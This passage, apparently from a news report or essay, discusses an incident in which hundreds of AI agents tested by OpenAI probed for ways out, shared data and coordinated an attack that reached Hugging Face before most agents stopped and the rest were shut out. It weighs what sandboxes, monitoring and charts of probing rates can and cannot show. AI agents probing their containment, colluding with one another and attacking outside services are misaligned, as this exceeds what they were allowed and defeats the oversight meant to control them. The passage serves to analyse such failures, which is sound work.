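The engineers cannot cite the incident as proof that their approach makes the risk tolerable, since OpenAI already had sandboxes, network controls and monitoring. Luck may also have limited the damage. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped almost simultaneously, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day, but the attack might have gone further if the others had not stopped.

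After the attack, OpenAI read the agents' reasoning and charted the rise in probing and data-sharing. People who want to measure rare failures can cite these charts as evidence that such behavior is measurable. A developer could track these rates and stop training or testing when they reach a set level. But OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the charts. Testing agents one at a time could have shown how often an agent looked for a way out, but not what hundreds of agents would do together once one had found it.
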